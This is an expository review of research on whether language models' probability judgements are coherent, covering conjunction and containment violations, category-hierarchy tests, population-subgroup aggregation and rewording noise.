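Zhu and colleagues also looked for better probabilities inside the model. They trained a second network to compress Gemma's internal activity so that one number changes sign when the question changes from an event to its opposite. The probabilities calculated from that number for an event and its opposite had a total only 0.04 away from 1. This fits the idea that the printed answers lose information the model has. But the sign change builds coherence into the method, and simply dividing each pair of printed answers by its total worked at least as well. Neither method made the answers more accurate.

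### When the model and the tester mean different things

In everyday speech, "probable" can mean something like "believable", and a detailed story may well be more believable than a bare claim. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer report studies in which people gave "probable" nonmathematical meanings. They object to applying the conjunction rule regardless of a question's content, because this treats intelligent inferences about a speaker's meaning as errors.

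The word "and" is ambiguous too. "The tender attracted German and French companies" describes some German companies and some French ones, not companies that are both. *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) found that many people who broke the conjunction rule had read "and" in a sense other than the logical one.

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson were among the researchers who tested whether the errors would persist without these misreadings. *Surprisingly Rational* describes two of the controls. In one, people placed bets, so the word "probability" never appeared, and the researchers confirmed that people understood "and" as intended. In the other, people chose between "A", "A and B" and "A and not B". The third option gave them little reason to read plain "A" as "A and not B". With these controls, error rates typically fell but remained between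 10% and 50%.

Asking how many women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, also avoids the word "probable". This wording typically lowers the error rate from over 80% to between 20% and 40%. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, also dispute the argument about "and" on theoretical grounds.

So misreading probably accounts for a large share of the errors in the Linda problem, but not all. The controls are much weaker evidence against the noise theory, because the remaining error rates are within its 50% limit.

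A language model that sees "a German company" and "a European company" side by side may take the second to mean a company from elsewhere in Europe. This misreading cannot explain violations that occur when the two questions are asked in separate sessions, because a model that sees only "a European company" has no such reason to exclude German ones.

An ambiguous label can mislead a model in either setting. Suppose a tester's list of industries places railway signalling under "construction", and a model sorting tender documents gives 0.6 to "signalling" and 0.2 to "construction". Many people use "construction" for buildings and track but not for electronics. On that reading, signalling is not a subcategory of construction, so the answers do not violate containment. Defining the label in the prompt should remove the apparent violation.

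### Training on authors who disagree

Training can also make a model's answers depend on context. Dragonevskiy proves that a model that perfectly predicts text by authors who disagree will assign the same claim different probabilities in different contexts.

In the simplest case, one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it, and each writes half of the training text. Their styles overlap but differ. The first author uses style 1 with probability (1 + r)/2 and style 2 otherwise, while the second does the reverse. A model that sees a question in style 1 should infer that the first author is the more likely source. If it predicts the text perfectly, its probability for the claim is

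(1 + r)/2 in style 1 and (1 − r)/2 in style 2.

If r is 0.4, the model answers 0.7 to one phrasing and 0.3 to the other. A bettor who sells the claim at 0.7 and buys it at 0.3 gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

The theorem concerns a single claim, but the same reasoning shows how a containment violation can arise. Suppose some authors in the training text expect a German company to win, and therefore a European one, while all the others expect a Chinese company to win. If the first group writes half of the text about German bidders but only 30% of the text about European bidders, a model that predicts this text perfectly will give a probability of 0.5 to a German winner and 0.3 to a European one, even though every author is consistent.

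Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence about who is writing in the training text, and one could argue from this that the model is doing nothing wrong. But someone who asks a deployed model a question chooses its language and format freely, and that choice is not evidence of who will win the contract. Training for prediction does not involve comparing answers to the same question in two formats, so more data or a larger model would not remove the difference. However, the theorem applies to pure prediction, and chat models are trained further in ways that may reduce the effect.

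Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for inconsistency by asking the same questions in Russian, with yes or no as answers, and in English, with true or false. Betting on the differences between the two versions gave an average guaranteed profit of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 0.02 against the middle one and 0.06 against the largest. The largest model was nearly consistent about capital cities and people's ages, but very inconsistent about mountain heights and river lengths, which it seemed less sure of. Dragonevskiy noticed this pattern only after seeing the data and does not count it as a test of the theorem.

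A training experiment on the smallest model gives better evidence that models need direct training to be consistent between formats. Rewarding only accuracy left the average profit at 0.12 to 0.14. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers, including answers that differed between formats, reduced it to 0.04.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different response to averaging, rewording and asking both questions together.

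| Source of the violation | Averaging repeated answers | Rewording the questions | Asking both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Violations fade | Violations come and go | Little change, unless the model uses one answer to produce the other |
| Fewer samples for "and" questions | Violations for unlikely combinations remain | They remain while there are still two conditions to check | They fade if both answers use the same samples |
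| Misreading or an ambiguous label | Violations remain | They disappear once the wording is clear | Some misreadings become more likely |
| Authors who disagree | Violations remain | Answers change with style, language and format | Violations fade, because both answers share a context |

Asking both questions together is the least informative of the three. It nearly removed incoherence for the dice events and for Andrews and Sarkar's stock returns, but the model can fit one answer to the other. That would hide a violation whatever its source, including real confusion about the categories.

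Averaging and rewording in separate sessions are more useful, provided the tester uses the same wordings and formats for both claims. If the violation remains, random noise or an unclear label is probably not the cause. The violation could still come from authors who disagree, because every wording of the question about Germany has to mention Germany. If that mention is enough to make the model predict more optimistic authors, its probability for a German winner will stay too high under every wording.

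## How often models break the rule on category hierarchies

Few researchers have directly compared the probabilities a model gives to categories and their subcategories. Joy ran the most complete test of this kind, giving two models 2,500 short texts to sort at two levels of detail. The models were Jev, which had failed the edited conjunction puzzle, and Laya, a small open model with about 421 million parameters. Both return only probabilities.

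The texts came from three public datasets. TREC has 500 factual questions, with 50 types of answer grouped into 6 broad categories such as "Numeric" and "Location". CLINC150 and MASSIVE contain requests to digital assistants, and Joy used 1,000 from each. CLINC150 has 150 labels in 10 categories, and MASSIVE has 60 labels in 18.

For each text, Joy asked three kinds of question separately:

- Which broad category does the text belong to?
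- Which narrow label fits it, with all the labels on one menu?
- If the text belongs to a given category, which of that category's labels fits it? (Joy repeated this question for every category.)

The first two questions test the sum rule. Write u(k) for the probability that the model gives category k directly, and a(k) for the total that it gives to the labels in that category. A coherent model would have u(k) = a(k) for every category. Joy measures the gap as

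½ Σₖ |u(k) − a(k)|.

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the gap is the amount of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two sets match. The average gap ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 across datasets for Jev, and from 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya.

Whenever the gap is above zero, at least one category has a lower probability than its labels combined, which breaks the sum rule. A containment violation requires a single label to have a higher probability than its category. Joy does not count how often this happened, but some of the examples show it. For the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?", Jev gave 0.83 to "Numeric: dist" (short for distance) and 0.71 to "Numeric". For a question about the colour of litmus paper in a strong acid, it gave 0.97 to the correct label and 0.09 to "Entity", the category containing that label.

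Laya's answers to the tennis question were even further apart. On the long menu, it gave "Entity: sport" a probability of 0.94, but gave the parent category "Entity" only 0.008. It gave "Numeric" 0.97, while all the numeric labels together got 0.003.

### The electricity bill

One of the requests in CLINC150 is "can you help me pay my electricity bill". When Jev chose among all 150 labels, it gave the correct one, "pay bill", a probability of 1.000. When it chose among the ten broad categories, it gave 0.000 to "banking", the parent category of "pay bill" in the dataset. It favoured "utility", which the dataset uses for tools such as a calculator.

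Under the dataset's hierarchy, this is the largest possible containment violation. A bettor who bought "banking" at 0 and sold "pay bill" at 1 would be guaranteed half of the total stake. Yet Jev seems to have interpreted the request correctly both times. An electricity company is a utility in everyday English, and the list of broad categories didn't show that the dataset uses the word differently. If Jev's interpretation of "banking" excludes paying the electricity company, then "pay bill" is not a subcategory of "banking" under that interpretation, and the two answers are compatible.

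This is the fourth view's explanation, and it fits another of Joy's examples. For a request to open an audiobook, Jev rated the correct label, "play audiobook", as certain but chose "audio" as the broad category. The dataset puts that label under "play". Joy selected these examples for their large changes in probability, so they do not show how common the problem is. One way to test the explanation is to define the categories on the menu and see whether the gap closes. Joy suggests varying the category wording in future work.

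Ambiguous category names explain the TREC results less well, because every narrow label includes the name of its category. Jev gave 0.97 to a label that began with "Entity" and 0.09 to "Entity" itself. It may still have read "Entity" differently when "Description" was one of only five alternatives, but the narrow label was clearly marked as a kind of entity.

Whatever the cause, if a company's software used Jev to pick a category first and then a label within it, the software would treat the request to pay a bill as a request for a calculator.

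### Rebuilding the answer through the parent category

Joy used the third kind of question to measure this effect. By the product rule, a label's probability should equal its category's probability times the label's probability within that category. For "pay bill", this product is zero because the probability for "banking" is 0.000. Joy calculated every label's probability this way and chose the most probable label. In a coherent model, the calculated probabilities would match the direct ones and accuracy would stay the same.

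| Dataset | Model | Average gap | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, rebuilt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% | 60.4% | −11.8 |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% | 68.1% | −22.9 |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% | 66.9% | −16.4 |
| TREC | Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% | 34.4% | +5.6 |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% | 44.4% | +21.3 |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% | 33.0% | +9.2 |

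On CLINC150, Jev was less accurate at choosing the broad category than the specific label. When it chose a label directly, it was right for 91.0% of the requests. A right label implies the right category, so these answers implied the right category at least 91.0% of the time. When asked for the category itself, Jev was right for only 68.3% of the requests. When it got the category right, it then picked the right label 94.6% of the time.

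Laya has the opposite problem. On TREC it chose the right category for 89.2% of the questions but the right label for only 28.8%. It seems to handle long menus poorly, since shuffling the options changed its direct answer in 62% to 77% of comparisons. Rebuilding uses shorter menus, with 15 labels at a time on CLINC150 instead of 150. On that dataset, rebuilding corrected 337 of Laya's answers and made 124 correct answers wrong. But the instructions, the menu length and Laya's built-in adjustment for menu length all changed together, so Joy can't say which of them mattered.

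Laya's confidence did not always become more trustworthy when its accuracy improved. On MASSIVE, its accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average calibration error also rose, from 0.046 to 0.124.

Menu order may also account for some of the gap between categories and labels. Joy shuffled the menus for 30 texts from each dataset. For Jev on CLINC150, this moved an average of 0.06 of the direct probability and 0.15 of the rebuilt probability. The category probabilities also moved by at most 0.15 on average, because the rebuilt labels in a category always add up to the category's probability. Order effects of this size could therefore produce an average gap of at most about 0.21, well below the 0.349 that Joy measured. By the same calculation, order effects are too small to explain the whole gap for Jev on MASSIVE, but they could explain it for Jev on TREC and for Laya on every dataset.

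So part of Jev's incoherence remains after this check, and ambiguous categories are a plausible explanation for the rest. The second view doesn't apply to either model, since neither writes reasoning that could be unfaithful.

### Confidence in a harder question

Quiz questions can also be nested. Answering "Where was the composer of *Finlandia* born?" takes two steps, identifying the composer and then recalling his birthplace. Anyone who gets both right also knows the answer to "Where was Jean Sibelius born?" Matta and colleagues built 1,500 such pairs from a dataset of two-step questions. The easier question in each pair included the correct answer to the first step.

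Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, answered each question 16 times. Its confidence was measured as the share of those answers that matched the most common one. On 31.0% of the pairs, it was more confident on the harder question.

Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by having the model judge its own answers. The violation rate fell to 4.9%, but this does not necessarily mean the model understood the categories better. Nearly all of the scores were close to 1.0, or certainty, and a model that gives 1.0 to both questions cannot break the rule. The researchers call this a ceiling effect.

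The same near-certain scores did very badly on tests where scoring everything near the maximum doesn't help. When the model gave several different answers to one question, its scores for them added up to about five or six on average, although only one answer could be right and the total should have been at most one. Given one right and one wrong answer, the scores ranked the right one higher only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 83% for repeated sampling.

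The 31.0% is more informative, but it probably overstates the incoherence, for two reasons. The first is sampling noise. Suppose the model's true rate of agreement is 0.7 on the harder question and 0.8 on the easier one, which the rule allows. With 16 answers to each question, the model will still agree more often on the harder one in about one pair in five.

The other reason is that the easier question contains new information. Suppose the model wrongly attributes *Finlandia* to Edvard Grieg. When asked where the work's composer was born, it may answer "Bergen", Grieg's birthplace, all 16 times. Once the question names Sibelius, its answers may be split between two Finnish towns. Its confidence has dropped, as a coherent person's would after learning that their first step was wrong. The rule applies only if the model would give the same answer to both questions, and here it would not.

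Matta and colleagues repeated the test on other models with smaller samples and found violation rates between 14% and 40%. The standard errors were 7 to 9 percentage points, so most of the differences between the models could be due to chance. The result fits the fourth view at least as well as it fits the idea that the models have incoherent beliefs.

### Narrower claims, broader claims and stronger evidence

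Freedman and Toni tested claims about the world instead of confidence in an answer. They had GPT-4o write claims whose truth is uncertain, each with a narrower and a broader version, and then checked them by hand. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. The broader version also allows the averages to be equal.

The seven models were all from 2024 or earlier. When simply asked for a percentage, they failed to rate the narrower claim below the original in 42% of pairs on average, and failed to rate the broader claim above it in 28%. GPT-4o was tested on smaller samples of 100 pairs each and failed in 34% and 26%, respectively.

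Some of these failures are probably ties, which Freedman and Toni count as failures although the containment rule allows them. A model that tends to answer in round numbers can give 70% to both versions of a claim. When the researchers instead averaged the most likely numbers, weighted by their token probabilities, exact ties became rare and GPT-4o's failure rates fell to 24% and 17%. Telling the models to think step by step barely changed the average rates, possibly because the models were still given only one claim at a time and couldn't compare the two.

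The resemblance view would predict the higher failure rate for narrower claims if the added details made those claims more convincing. But GPT-4o may have changed the claims less when narrowing them than when broadening them. Freedman and Toni did not measure how well each detail fitted, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Newer models do much better on plain conjunctions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models in English and found that each gave "A and B" a higher probability than "A" between 0% and 10% of the time. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never made this error. The models received each question separately, so they couldn't avoid the error just by comparing the two statements. This is limited evidence against the idea that these models generally judge probability by resemblance, since the test has only ten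 sets of conjunction questions in each language.

The same models did far worse on graded evidence. Cho and Koshiyama wrote scenarios in four versions, each with stronger evidence for or against an outcome, so the probability should keep rising or keep falling. The models' ratings moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the steps. Across ten languages, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.5% errors on conjunctions, but its error rate on graded evidence was at least 29% in every language.

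Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training after the first stage corrects one-step rules more easily than consistent updating over several steps. Alternatively, neighbouring versions of a scenario may differ so slightly that a little noise is enough to reverse their order. Rating "A and B" as more probable than "A" is always an error, whereas the right order for graded evidence depends on whether the test's designers judged each detail correctly. Graded reversals are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will rate a subcategory as more probable than its parent category.

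*OptimismBench* also reports a test in which 16 models gave separate probabilities for the success and failure of the same plan. Fourteen gave totals that averaged 4 to 17 points above 100%. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as optimism, but the total would be the same if the two answers were swapped, and a model that overrates whichever outcome the question names would get the same score. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, put both success and failure above 50% on average. On a category hierarchy, a habit like this would inflate the probability of each subcategory, so the subcategories would add up to more than their parent.

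### Jev on three exclusive labels

Jev shows this pattern clearly. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested it on 160 texts, each with exactly one of three labels. For 100 of the texts, the label stated whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, it stated whether a medical abstract supports a "yes", a "no" or no clear answer to a research question. Li and colleagues asked Jev ten questions about each text, such as whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is either Y or Z. The questions defined the labels and stated that exactly one applied, so there was less room for misunderstanding than in Joy's test.

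When Jev was asked about one label at a time, its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and the total was above 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Containment violations were much less common. In 8.4% of comparisons, Jev rated "the label is Y" more than 0.05 higher than "the label is either Y or Z" or "the label is not X", although each of these must be at least as probable as "the label is Y".

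It makes sense that the sum rule failed more often than the containment rule. The probability of "Y or Z" should exceed that of Y by the probability of Z, so Jev can overrate Y and still satisfy containment unless Z is very unlikely.

A pull towards 0.5, like the one in Costello and Watts's noise theory, explains only some of Jev's errors. When exactly one of three labels applies, the probabilities of single labels must average 1/3 and those of pairs must average 2/3. In their formula, (1 − 2d)P + d, where P is the true probability, setting d to 0.14 raises the average for single labels by 0.047 and lowers the average for pairs by the same amount. Jev's averages were 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for questions of the form "either Y or Z". But for "not X", which describes the same pair, its average was 0.007 too high, whereas the formula predicts 0.047 too low.

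The wording of the question also mattered. On average, Jev gave "either Y or Z" a probability 0.05 lower than "not X", the opposite of what support theory predicts for people.

Random variation between runs does not explain the result. Jev's answers to the same question differed by only 0.012 on average between two runs, while the sum of its probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1 by 0.064, about five times what this variation would produce. A pull towards 0.5 can't explain the containment violations either, because it keeps probabilities in the same order. The remaining explanations are mostly the wording of the questions or real incoherence, which Li and colleagues can't separate because they phrased each question only one way.

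Sending all ten questions in a single request left Jev's answers as incoherent as before. The same change had made GPT-OSS-120B almost perfectly coherent about stock returns, probably because it could make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Jev may answer questions independently even when they arrive together, in which case bundling them would not help.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, in two ways. When they read its token probabilities for "yes" and "no", it rated a single label more than 0.05 above a pair of labels that included it in 14.5% of comparisons. The probabilities of the three labels summed to only 0.71 on average, and in 196 of 480 statement-negation pairs, "no" was the more likely answer to both. When the model stated its probabilities in writing, the totals for a statement and its negation were slightly too high instead of much too low.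 The totals can therefore be too low or too high depending on the elicitation method, so one method alone can't show which reflects the model's beliefs.

### Populations and their subgroups

Averages and counts have to agree across levels too. If a population is made up of two equal-sized groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy, then 50% of the whole population supports it. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested leading models against this rule. They repeatedly split a population in two, asked the model about each smaller group, and combined the answers, weighted by group size.

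The combined subgroup estimates often differed from the model's direct estimates for the whole population. When the model estimated people's responses, the combined estimates were often closer to real human data than the direct ones, and finer divisions tended to work better. Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the macro fallacy. They conclude that the models contain relevant information about the subgroups but do not reliably use it when estimating for the whole population.

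A model in this position still represents which group contains which, but it answers the question about the whole group without accounting for the parts. Similarly, a model might answer a question about "a European company" without accounting for the strong German bidder. This is evidence against the simplest version of the first view, in which the model lacks the knowledge.

In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) found a similar failure in population estimates. The US census divides areas called tracts into smaller block groups, whose populations add up exactly to the tract's. The researchers asked models to estimate the populations of 30 tracts around Chicago and their 89 block groups, one area at a time. For two recent reasoning models, gpt-6.1-sol and grok-4.7, the sum of the block-group estimates differed from the tract estimate by a median of 12.0% and 12.6%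 respectively, even after averaging three runs. Random variation alone would have produced about 5% or 6%. In the worst case, grok-4.7's block-group estimates added up to 78% more than its tract estimate. Giving gpt-6.1-sol more time to reason did not reduce its median error.

The models' estimates were too close to a typical size. When one block group had ten times as many people as another, grok-4.7's estimates typically differed by a factor of only 2.2. If every block group gets a similar estimate, the total rises with the number of block groups even when the tract has no more people. Across the nine model settings that Shah and colleagues tested, the totals were too low for tracts with two block groups and too high for tracts with five. Only two of the tracts had five block groups, but a larger study of 300 tracts confirmed that the totals rise with the number of block groups.

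Ordinary statistical regressions that estimated each area separately had the same problem, with median errors of 12% to 17% when they used land area or location, so the problem need not come from confusion about geography. Guessing close to the average is sensible when information is poor, but doing so separately for each area is enough to stop the estimates for the parts from adding up to the estimate for the whole. This strongly supports the fourth view's claim that sensible separate estimates can be incoherent together. However, the cause here is a consistent pull toward the average rather than random noise, so averaging more answers would not remove the error.

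The category's name alone also affected the models' estimates. Some tracts have only one block group, so both names refer to the same place. In the larger study, the models estimated 17% to 29% fewer people in such places when the question called them block groups rather than tracts. This error is in the direction that containment allows, since a block group can have fewer people than its tract but not more.

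### What each study counts as a violation

| Study | What the testers compared | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | A category with the total of its labels | The size of any difference, in either direction | Average gap of 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya |
| Matta and colleagues | A two-step question with its last step | Higher confidence in the two-step question | 31.0% with repeated answers, 4.9% with near-certain scores |
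| Freedman and Toni | A claim with a narrower or broader version | The wrong order or a tie | 42% for narrower claims and 28% for broader ones |
| Cho and Koshiyama, conjunctions | "A and B" with "A" | A higher probability for "A and B" | 0% to 10% in English |
| Cho and Koshiyama, graded evidence | Neighbouring versions of a scenario | A change in the wrong direction | 28% to 33% in English |
| Li and colleagues | A label with a pair of labels containing it | A label more than 0.05 above the pair | 8.4% for Jev and 14.5% for Qwen3.8-27B |
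| Wolf and colleagues | A population with the weighted average of its subgroups | Any disagreement between the two | Widespread violations |
| Shah and colleagues | A tract with the total of its block groups | The difference as a share of the tract estimate | Median of 12.0% and 12.6% for the two main models |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because they depend too much on what counts as a violation. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would fail all of Freedman and Toni's comparisons, where a tie counts as a failure, but would have no violations on Cho and Koshiyama's conjunctions or Li and colleagues' containment checks.

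## Whether violations persist when the question is reworded

Repeating a question word for word is a weak test of the noise explanation. Jev made the same choice in all 500 runs of each conjunction puzzle from Imperatrice and colleagues, but that choice was right for the original version and wrong for the edited one. So a model's answers can be repeatable and still depend on the wording.

Matta and colleagues measured this dependence by asking Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking for the same facts in two phrasings, 16 times each. The share of answers that agreed differed by 0.163 on average between the phrasings. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.11 if 80% of the answers to each phrasing agreed. But when they raised the number of answers from 4 to 16 in a test of six models, the difference grew, whereas a difference caused by sampling noise would have shrunk. In the test by Li and colleagues,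 describing the same event differently also changed Jev's answers, by about as much as the sum of its probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1.

### A probability and its parts

Potash measured how much incoherence remains after averaging out the effect of wording. In one test item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model has to infer from the records which kind the Vigoum Gazette is. In five separate sessions, the model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that the Gazette is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each case.

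The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law of total probability combines these into the probability of closure:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash calls the combined figure the decomposition. A coherent model's direct answer equals its decomposition, even if both are wrong. Potash measures the gap between them in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

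gap = log-odds(direct answer) − log-odds(decomposition).

If a model answered 0.36 for closure and got all the parts right, the gap would be 0.24. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. Small differences between unlikely events still count, because a change from 1% to 2% is about as large in log-odds as a change from 33% to 50%.

Other items ask the model to diagnose a faulty machine from an inspection log, predict the effect of an intervention from a table of counts, or judge a claim that combines several smaller claims about invented people and companies. Some items state every probability, and others use only words such as "usually". Potash computed the correct answer to every question. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which included 60 items in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability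 that".

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

Suppose three wordings of one question give gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and three wordings of another give −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The average absolute gap is 0.3 for both questions.

For the first question, the gaps average 0.3 and have a sample variance of 0.04, so the rewording noise is √0.04, or 0.2. Averaging three gaps leaves a third of the noise variance, about 0.013. Subtracting that from the squared average, 0.09, gives 0.077, so the persistent incoherence is √0.077, or about 0.28.

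The gaps for the second question average 0.1 and have a variance of 0.16, so the noise is 0.4. Subtracting a third of the variance from the squared average gives a negative number, so the estimate of persistent incoherence is zero. Potash averages the variances and the squared averages over many questions before taking square roots, because three wordings of a single question provide little information on their own.

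| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
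| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The average gap uses only the first wording and covers more questions than the other two measures, so the columns do not add up.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers that differed from their decompositions by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap and similar noise, but as the wording changed, GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero, while Gemini's varied around nonzero values. Based on the table, averaging over ten wordings would reduce GLM's typical (root-mean-square) gap from 0.54 to 0.20 and Gemini's from 0.57 to 0.32. Averaging over more wordings of a similar kind would never reduce Gemini's gap below 0.28.

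Even so, noise makes up most of a single gap in every model. If we square the figures in the table, persistent incoherence accounts for about 4% of the total for GLM, 24% for Gemini and 44% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the largest share. The fourth view therefore explains more than half of the incoherence a tester would see after asking each question once. Potash asked each wording only once, so this noise also includes variation that would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same.

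The estimates of persistent incoherence are based on 83 comparisons from 57 items. The intervals for GLM and Gemini overlap, so the difference between them may be smaller than it looks. The three wordings differ only in their opening words, so any distortion caused by a phrase they share, such as a company's name, will count as persistent incoherence.

The persistent gaps also differed in direction. On claims that combined several smaller claims, Haiku's direct answers were too high given the parts, by an average of 0.22, when the item stated every number. Gemini's were too low, by 0.32, when the item used only words. Judging combinations by resemblance would make both models overrate them, so it does not explain Gemini's low answers. A fixed correction would not help much, because the gap changes from item to item.

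When the machine and news-source items stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On combined claims stated only in words, Gemini's average gap rose to 0.64 and Haiku's to 0.80. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but far off on a few, including some that stated every number.

Models that succeed on such items may do less well on questions that depend on memory. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model in Potash's study, where the prompts supplied the evidence. In the census study by Shah and colleagues, where the questions did not supply it, the model's estimates for block groups differed from its own estimates for whole tracts by a median of 12%.

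### Larger gaps and larger errors

Within every model, the direct answer tended to be further from the truth when the gap was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for gaps above 0.5 as for gaps of at most 0.1.

Arithmetic forces part of this relation. If the direct answer and the decomposition are 0.5 apart, they cannot both be less than 0.25 from the truth. In general,

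size of the gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the decomposition.

So a large gap means that at least one of the two figures is wrong, but not necessarily the direct answer. The direct answer was usually worse where the gap was large. This is partly an empirical finding, because the gap alone doesn't guarantee it, though hard questions may simply make every answer worse. A small gap doesn't show that either figure is right, because both can be wrong by similar amounts in the same direction. Where the gap was at most 0.1, the direct answers still missed the truth by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average.

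When the direct answer and the decomposition differed by more than 0.5, Gemini's direct answer was usually worse, with an average error of 1.68 against 1.25 for its decomposition. The decomposition was worse for Haiku (1.41 against 0.89) and DeepSeek (1.09 against 0.75). DeepSeek's largest errors were in the probabilities of the hidden facts, such as whether a source is careful. GLM's two figures were equally inaccurate, and GPT and Opus had too few large gaps to compare. Always replacing the direct answer with the decomposition would improve Gemini's answers slightly and make Haiku's worse.

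One error has a clear cause. A table showed how many of 300 batteries from two production lines had kept most of their capacity after slow or fast charging. Potash asked how likely a randomly chosen battery, from either line, would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, and those came disproportionately from one line. The right answer was 0.605, and DeepSeek's answers about the parts combined to exactly that, so it had the information it needed but answered a related question instead.

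### Longer reasoning

The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Grok, GLM and Gemini wrote 9 to 18 times as much and were less coherent. But the models also differ in size and training, and Potash could not give them equal reasoning effort.

Comparing different questions within one model can also mislead, because a hard question can both lengthen the reasoning and widen the gap. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that models wrote longer reasoning about questions on which people disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question. Models' ratings were no more coherent on the wording that drew more reasoning. The correlations between reasoning length and the size of the gap ran from −0.08 to +0.13, and every model's interval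 included zero.

This does not mean that reasoning is useless for coherence. All seven models reasoned to some extent, and studies that compare some reasoning with none usually find an improvement:

- In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort raised its consistency across equivalent versions of a logic problem by 16.8 percentage points. On the longest problems, high effort still achieved only 67% consistency.
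- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 models' preferences kept a consistent order as the stakes changed. With reasoning, the smallest model did so in 58.2% of cases, more than the 41.3% of the standard model without it.
- In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), reasoning reduced the rate of mismatched answers to paraphrases from 17.7% to 12.5% for the smallest Qwen-3 model, but only from 3.3% to 3.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

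Matta and colleagues found that telling an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced its average deviation from the product rule by 41% but hardly changed its sensitivity to paraphrase. Plausibly, some reasoning helps with calculation, but more of it adds little further coherence. Potash only observed natural differences in reasoning length, so an experiment that changed the effort setting on the same questions could still find a benefit.

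### Stability under other beliefs

A belief that survives rewording may still lose probability when the model considers something else it takes to be possible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes its belief about Oslo less secure. The paper defines a belief's stability as the share of other statements, among those the model does not reject, that leave the belief's probability above a threshold when assumed to be true.

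The probabilities were estimated from the internal activity of 12 open models released in 2024 and early 2025. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. In a typical model, a belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

To test whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence for any single combination is weaker, since the interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and entirely below zero in one.

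The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, but making them so typically took a correction of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. So a model's probabilities can be nearly coherent even if its beliefs shift under pressure. The measure covers only statements the model treats as true, so it doesn't apply directly to a forecast of 0.3.

### A containment test with reworded questions

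Containment is a special case of the law that Potash tested. A German company can win only if a European one does, so the law requires

P(German) = P(European) × P(German, given European).

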